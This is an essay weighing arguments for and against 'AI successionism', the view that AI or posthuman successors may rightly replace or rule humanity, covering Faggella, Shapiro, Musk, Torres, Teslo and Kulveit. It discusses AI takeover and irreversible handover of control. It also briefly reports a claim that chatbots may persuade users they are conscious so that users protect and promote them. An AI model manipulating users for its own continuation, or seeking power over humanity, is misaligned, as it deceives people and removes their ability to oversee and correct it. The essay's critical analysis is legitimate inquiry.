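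In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, a writer on AI and former successionist, says that Faggella's case requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. Shapiro expects machines to surpass us in almost every capability that matters, because people always want better tools and no law of physics makes human intelligence the limit. But he calls the step from "superior" to "must take over" a non sequitur. He also doubts that machines would be better judges of worth, since they might be indifferent to life, while even flawed humans try to preserve other species.

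Faggella could answer Shapiro's suspicion of misanthropy by saying that he needn't despise humanity to think something else could carry the flame further. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why humanity has to go, because a successor could do this while humanity survives.

Shapiro's logic is stronger than his prediction that replacement is unlikely, which rests on the claim that nobody will invest in a machine meant to supplant humanity. Investors already pay for machines meant to supplant accountants and drivers, and a long series of such investments could leave people with little to do or decide, even though no investor wanted that. Shapiro considers this possibility but says only that he isn't convinced, and that he finds it just as easy to imagine people using advanced AI to become healthier and more beautiful while keeping human bodies.

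### How the dispute became public

Faggella gave his talk in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium in New York. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. A researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had been trained on human writing and so in some sense the human spirit would live on. Libraries also preserve human writing, so the same reasoning would make it all right for a plague to kill everyone if it left the libraries intact.

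Samuel concludes that successionism isn't a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence that the view is influential is stronger than her evidence that it is widely held. Faggella told a guest who disagreed with him that they were probably in "the only room in the country" where the guest would be in the minority. Some of the technology leaders she counts as supporters have said little about replacement. For example, her evidence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a post in which he boasted to Verdon about speed: "you cannot outaccelerate me".

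The statistician Olle Häggström has also written an article about successionism. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls its supporters "cheerful apocalyptics".

Samuel herself answers that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view. She says value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Bernard Williams had defended loyalty to humanity in much the same way. But if AI systems become conscious, they may be valuable to themselves, and both arguments would then apply to them as well as to us.

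But Samuel also thinks the usual defence of humanity is too timid. Pope Leo recently wrote that people must "remain profoundly human" in the age of AI, and she takes him to represent the view that technology should cure diseases but not enhance the species. She replies that humans have never stayed the same, since even farming changed the shape of our jaws. She calls for a new humanism that can say which changes to embrace and which to refuse. In effect, she accepts Hanson's point that our descendants will differ from us but denies that this obliges us to accept whatever comes. Her position is probably closer to what most people believe than either keeping humanity as it is or accepting its replacement.

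### Musk's bootloader

In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and hands over control. Musk used the phrase again on 5 October 2026, but this time wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

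Many readers took this as a conversion. The philosopher Émile Torres collects several reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a rival of Musk's company xAI, took him to mean that we are building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) connected the post with a huge chip factory that Musk's companies are building in Texas. The magazine asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and got no immediate reply. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious, saying that Musk now presented what he had once warned about as a possible success but still had concerns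 about safety.

The post claims less than most of these readings suggest. It calls one outcome a success for humanity but doesn't say what should happen to humanity afterwards. A bootloader does nothing once the main system is running, but it stays on the machine because the computer will need it the next time it starts. The comparison suggests that people would become unimportant, which is bad enough, but not that anyone should get rid of them.

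Other evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* had already concluded in February that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AI systems were conscious and intelligent. If so, Musk had moved close to the position he says he once heard from Larry Page. Yet in April Musk testified that he cares more about humans than about AI. Mowshowitz also warns that Musk often says things he must know to be false, so neither a post nor a podcast remark is strong evidence of what he will do. The factory and the rockets are stronger evidence, but he could build both for other reasons.

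### Enhanced and uploaded humans

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" draws attention to people who want new machines to displace us, and away from a larger group who want altered humans to do so. People in the larger group hope to enhance their bodies and brains, merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Many of them strongly oppose being replaced by AI, but the beings they hope to become would also succeed ordinary humans, who might be just as obsolete.

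Altman is one of Torres's examples. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in 2017 that people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading after his death. In May he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. He could have meant both the 2017 statement and the one in May, because someone who expects to become partly digital won't think of the result as a replacement.

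Torres distinguishes creating a posthuman species from letting it replace ours. Someone who wants to create posthumans but not be replaced by them holds what Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres finds this view wholly implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up land and energy that posthumans could use.

Many people make the same prediction about AI systems. Torres also makes it about enhanced humans, so this fear doesn't depend on whether the powerful beings have human ancestors, and it passes the double-standard test. But the prediction may be too confident. The first uploaded people would have family and friends who were not uploaded, and most would presumably want them to live. That protection would weaken over the generations, as family ties do between distant cousins.

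The objection also treats morally different endings as the same. If everyone freely chose to upload and each upload was the same person, the species would end without anyone dying. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person or only a copy. But even if it were only a copy, choosing to upload would differ from being displaced by people who have. Torres calls both outlooks "pro-extinctionist" and includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because he has written hopefully about enhancement and uploading. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out. Torres is therefore mostly predicting where such hopes would lead, and only partly reporting what people want.

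Torres's objection exposes a possible inconsistency among people who fear AI. Someone may oppose replacement by AI because it would end biological humanity, yet look forward to a future of uploaded minds, which would also end it. Hanson could fairly accuse them of favouritism, because they are using ancestry to excuse one ending and condemn the other. Their position is stronger if they object that AI might kill people who want to live or create a future that nobody could enjoy, because they can apply that standard to uploads too.

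### Handing over control to a trusted AI

Some people who want humanity to survive would still give up control of the future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this "handoverism" and uses "successionism" only for those who accept extinction. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, says many people in AI there see rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her it wasn't his preferred future, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than everyone dying.

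Teslo's main written example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who had earlier listed his own conditions for a successor. As she understands him, he favours building a godlike AI, ensuring it is fully aligned, and then asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She asks how anyone could ensure full alignment. She also doubts that democracy would mean much in such a world, where people might live comfortably but no longer choose their direction.

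Alexander's proposal is evidence against the charge of prejudice in his case. He takes the danger of AI seriously enough to have challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about it, but he would hardly want to put an AI system in charge of everything if he dreaded such systems because they were alien. He fears AI systems with bad aims and would trust one with good aims further than most people would trust any human ruler. Torres reports that *AI 2040*, a plan by several well-known people in AI safety, also ends with people willingly handing power to AI systems they have come to trust.

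Teslo's objection doesn't rest on prejudice either. The people of a well-run colony may want independence because they want to make their own decisions, even if they expect to govern themselves worse, and without thinking badly of the governor. A supporter of handover could answer that most people already leave interest rates and drug safety to experts. But governments can dismiss those experts, and citizens can dismiss the government. A handover that people could reverse would be much closer to ordinary delegation, though it might be hard to keep reversible if the AI system were far more capable than anyone trying to take the power back.

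### Explaining the other side's belief

In his essay, Kulveit asks why successionism spreads and sets aside whether it is true. The essay draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Beliefs that lead to conflicting predictions also produce error, which people feel as the discomfort called cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the conflict brings relief, so people adopt it and pass it on even if it is false.

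Kulveit thinks AI creates several such conflicts:

- People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but want to see themselves as good.
- People value their skills and achievements, but expect machines to make them obsolete.
- The thought of a catastrophe is too painful to dwell on.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Technology has mostly made life better, so it is hard to believe that this time it might not.

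Successionism settles all of these at once, because a builder who believes it can see himself as a hero on the right side of history and expect a good future. Kulveit acknowledges that other ideas also offer relief, such as the belief that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

He thinks successionism draws on older ideas, including contempt for human weakness, belief that progress is inevitable, the notion that AI systems are our children, and the charge of prejudice. He suggests that people who grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement are easily moved when someone describes the defence of humanity as a kind of bigotry. He adds that chatbots may now spread such ideas themselves, because a chatbot that persuades its users it is conscious can get them to protect and promote it.

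Hanson's story about an ancient wariness of strangers works the same way. Each man describes his opponents' belief as a response to a feeling. Both may be right about many people, but that would not show that the belief is wrong.

Explaining why people hold a belief can cancel the support their opinion gave it, but doesn't make the belief less likely than it was before you knew their opinion. Suppose you give successionism a 20 per cent chance of being right. You then learn that some very clever AI researchers accept it, and you think they would be three times as likely to do so if it were right. Your estimate should rise to about 43 per cent. If Kulveit then convinces you that they would have accepted it just as readily if it were wrong, their opinion is no evidence either way, and your estimate should return to 20 per cent but not fall below it. The same applies to anyone who began to fear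 AI because clever people did and then found Hanson's story about instinct convincing.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar criticism in a comment on the essay. He thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. He would have preferred three essays: a neutral one on how ideas spread, one arguing against successionism, and one on why successionism in particular has spread. Another reader strongly disagreed, writing that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous and that Kulveit had shown how someone becomes one of them.

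Kulveit replied that he has similar worries about how fear of AI spreads. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If such explanations weaken true beliefs as easily as false ones, a reader whose confidence slips has learned little about whether the belief is true. Kulveit does give direct arguments against successionism in an appendix. One is that advocates often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be good, then act as though they had shown that the succession we are likely to get would be good.

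His theory predicts that if distress drives the belief, successionism should be most common among people who both build AI and take its dangers seriously. The researchers at Faggella's symposium fit this prediction, but so would people who liked the idea first and went to work in AI because of it. One reader also doubted that most successionists had ever felt the distress, since they seemed never to have considered that AI might go badly. Interviewing researchers when they join a company and again some years later would help distinguish these possibilities.

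### People who have not agreed to be replaced

Most people don't seem to want this future. Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings. This is an assertion, not a poll result, and the guests at Faggella's symposium, at least, are exceptions. Shapiro doubts that even a sizeable minority would go along with Faggella.

The available polls don't measure support for replacement by AI, but they cover related questions. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. People who want proof that they can control an AI are unlikely to want it to replace them. The institute campaigns against a race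 to build such systems, which is a reason to check the wording of its questions.

Some advocates expect opinion to change once people understand what a posthuman future could offer. They may be right, since people often come to accept things that first repelled them. But a surgeon who believes a patient would agree to an operation if she knew more still has to explain it and wait for her answer. Likewise, if people would endorse succession on reflection, that is a reason to give them time to reflect.

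Kulveit also argues that extinction would betray the past generations who struggled to bring us here. Hanson's point that our ancestors would have voted against most past changes is a good answer to this. The objection that people have not consented is much stronger when it comes from living people who would lose their own lives, or who want children and grandchildren and might be unable to have them.

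Kulveit says that the main ways of carrying out succession are force and trickery. Shiller had suggested a gentler way, in which people choose to have fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the population would fall from 8.3 billion to almost nobody in 33 generations, or about 800 years. Nobody would have to break a law, die early, or agree to the final result.

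Humanity would disappear voluntarily only if everyone chose not to have children. If 99 per cent of people had none, and the remaining 83 million doubled every two decades, as the Amish and the Haredim have, there would be 8.3 billion people again in about 130 years. Land shortages might slow this growth, especially if machines owned most of the land. But as long as some people want large families and are free to have them, a voluntary process won't eliminate humans, though it may leave them with a small share of the world's wealth and power. Anyone who wants humanity to disappear would eventually have to stop those families from having children.
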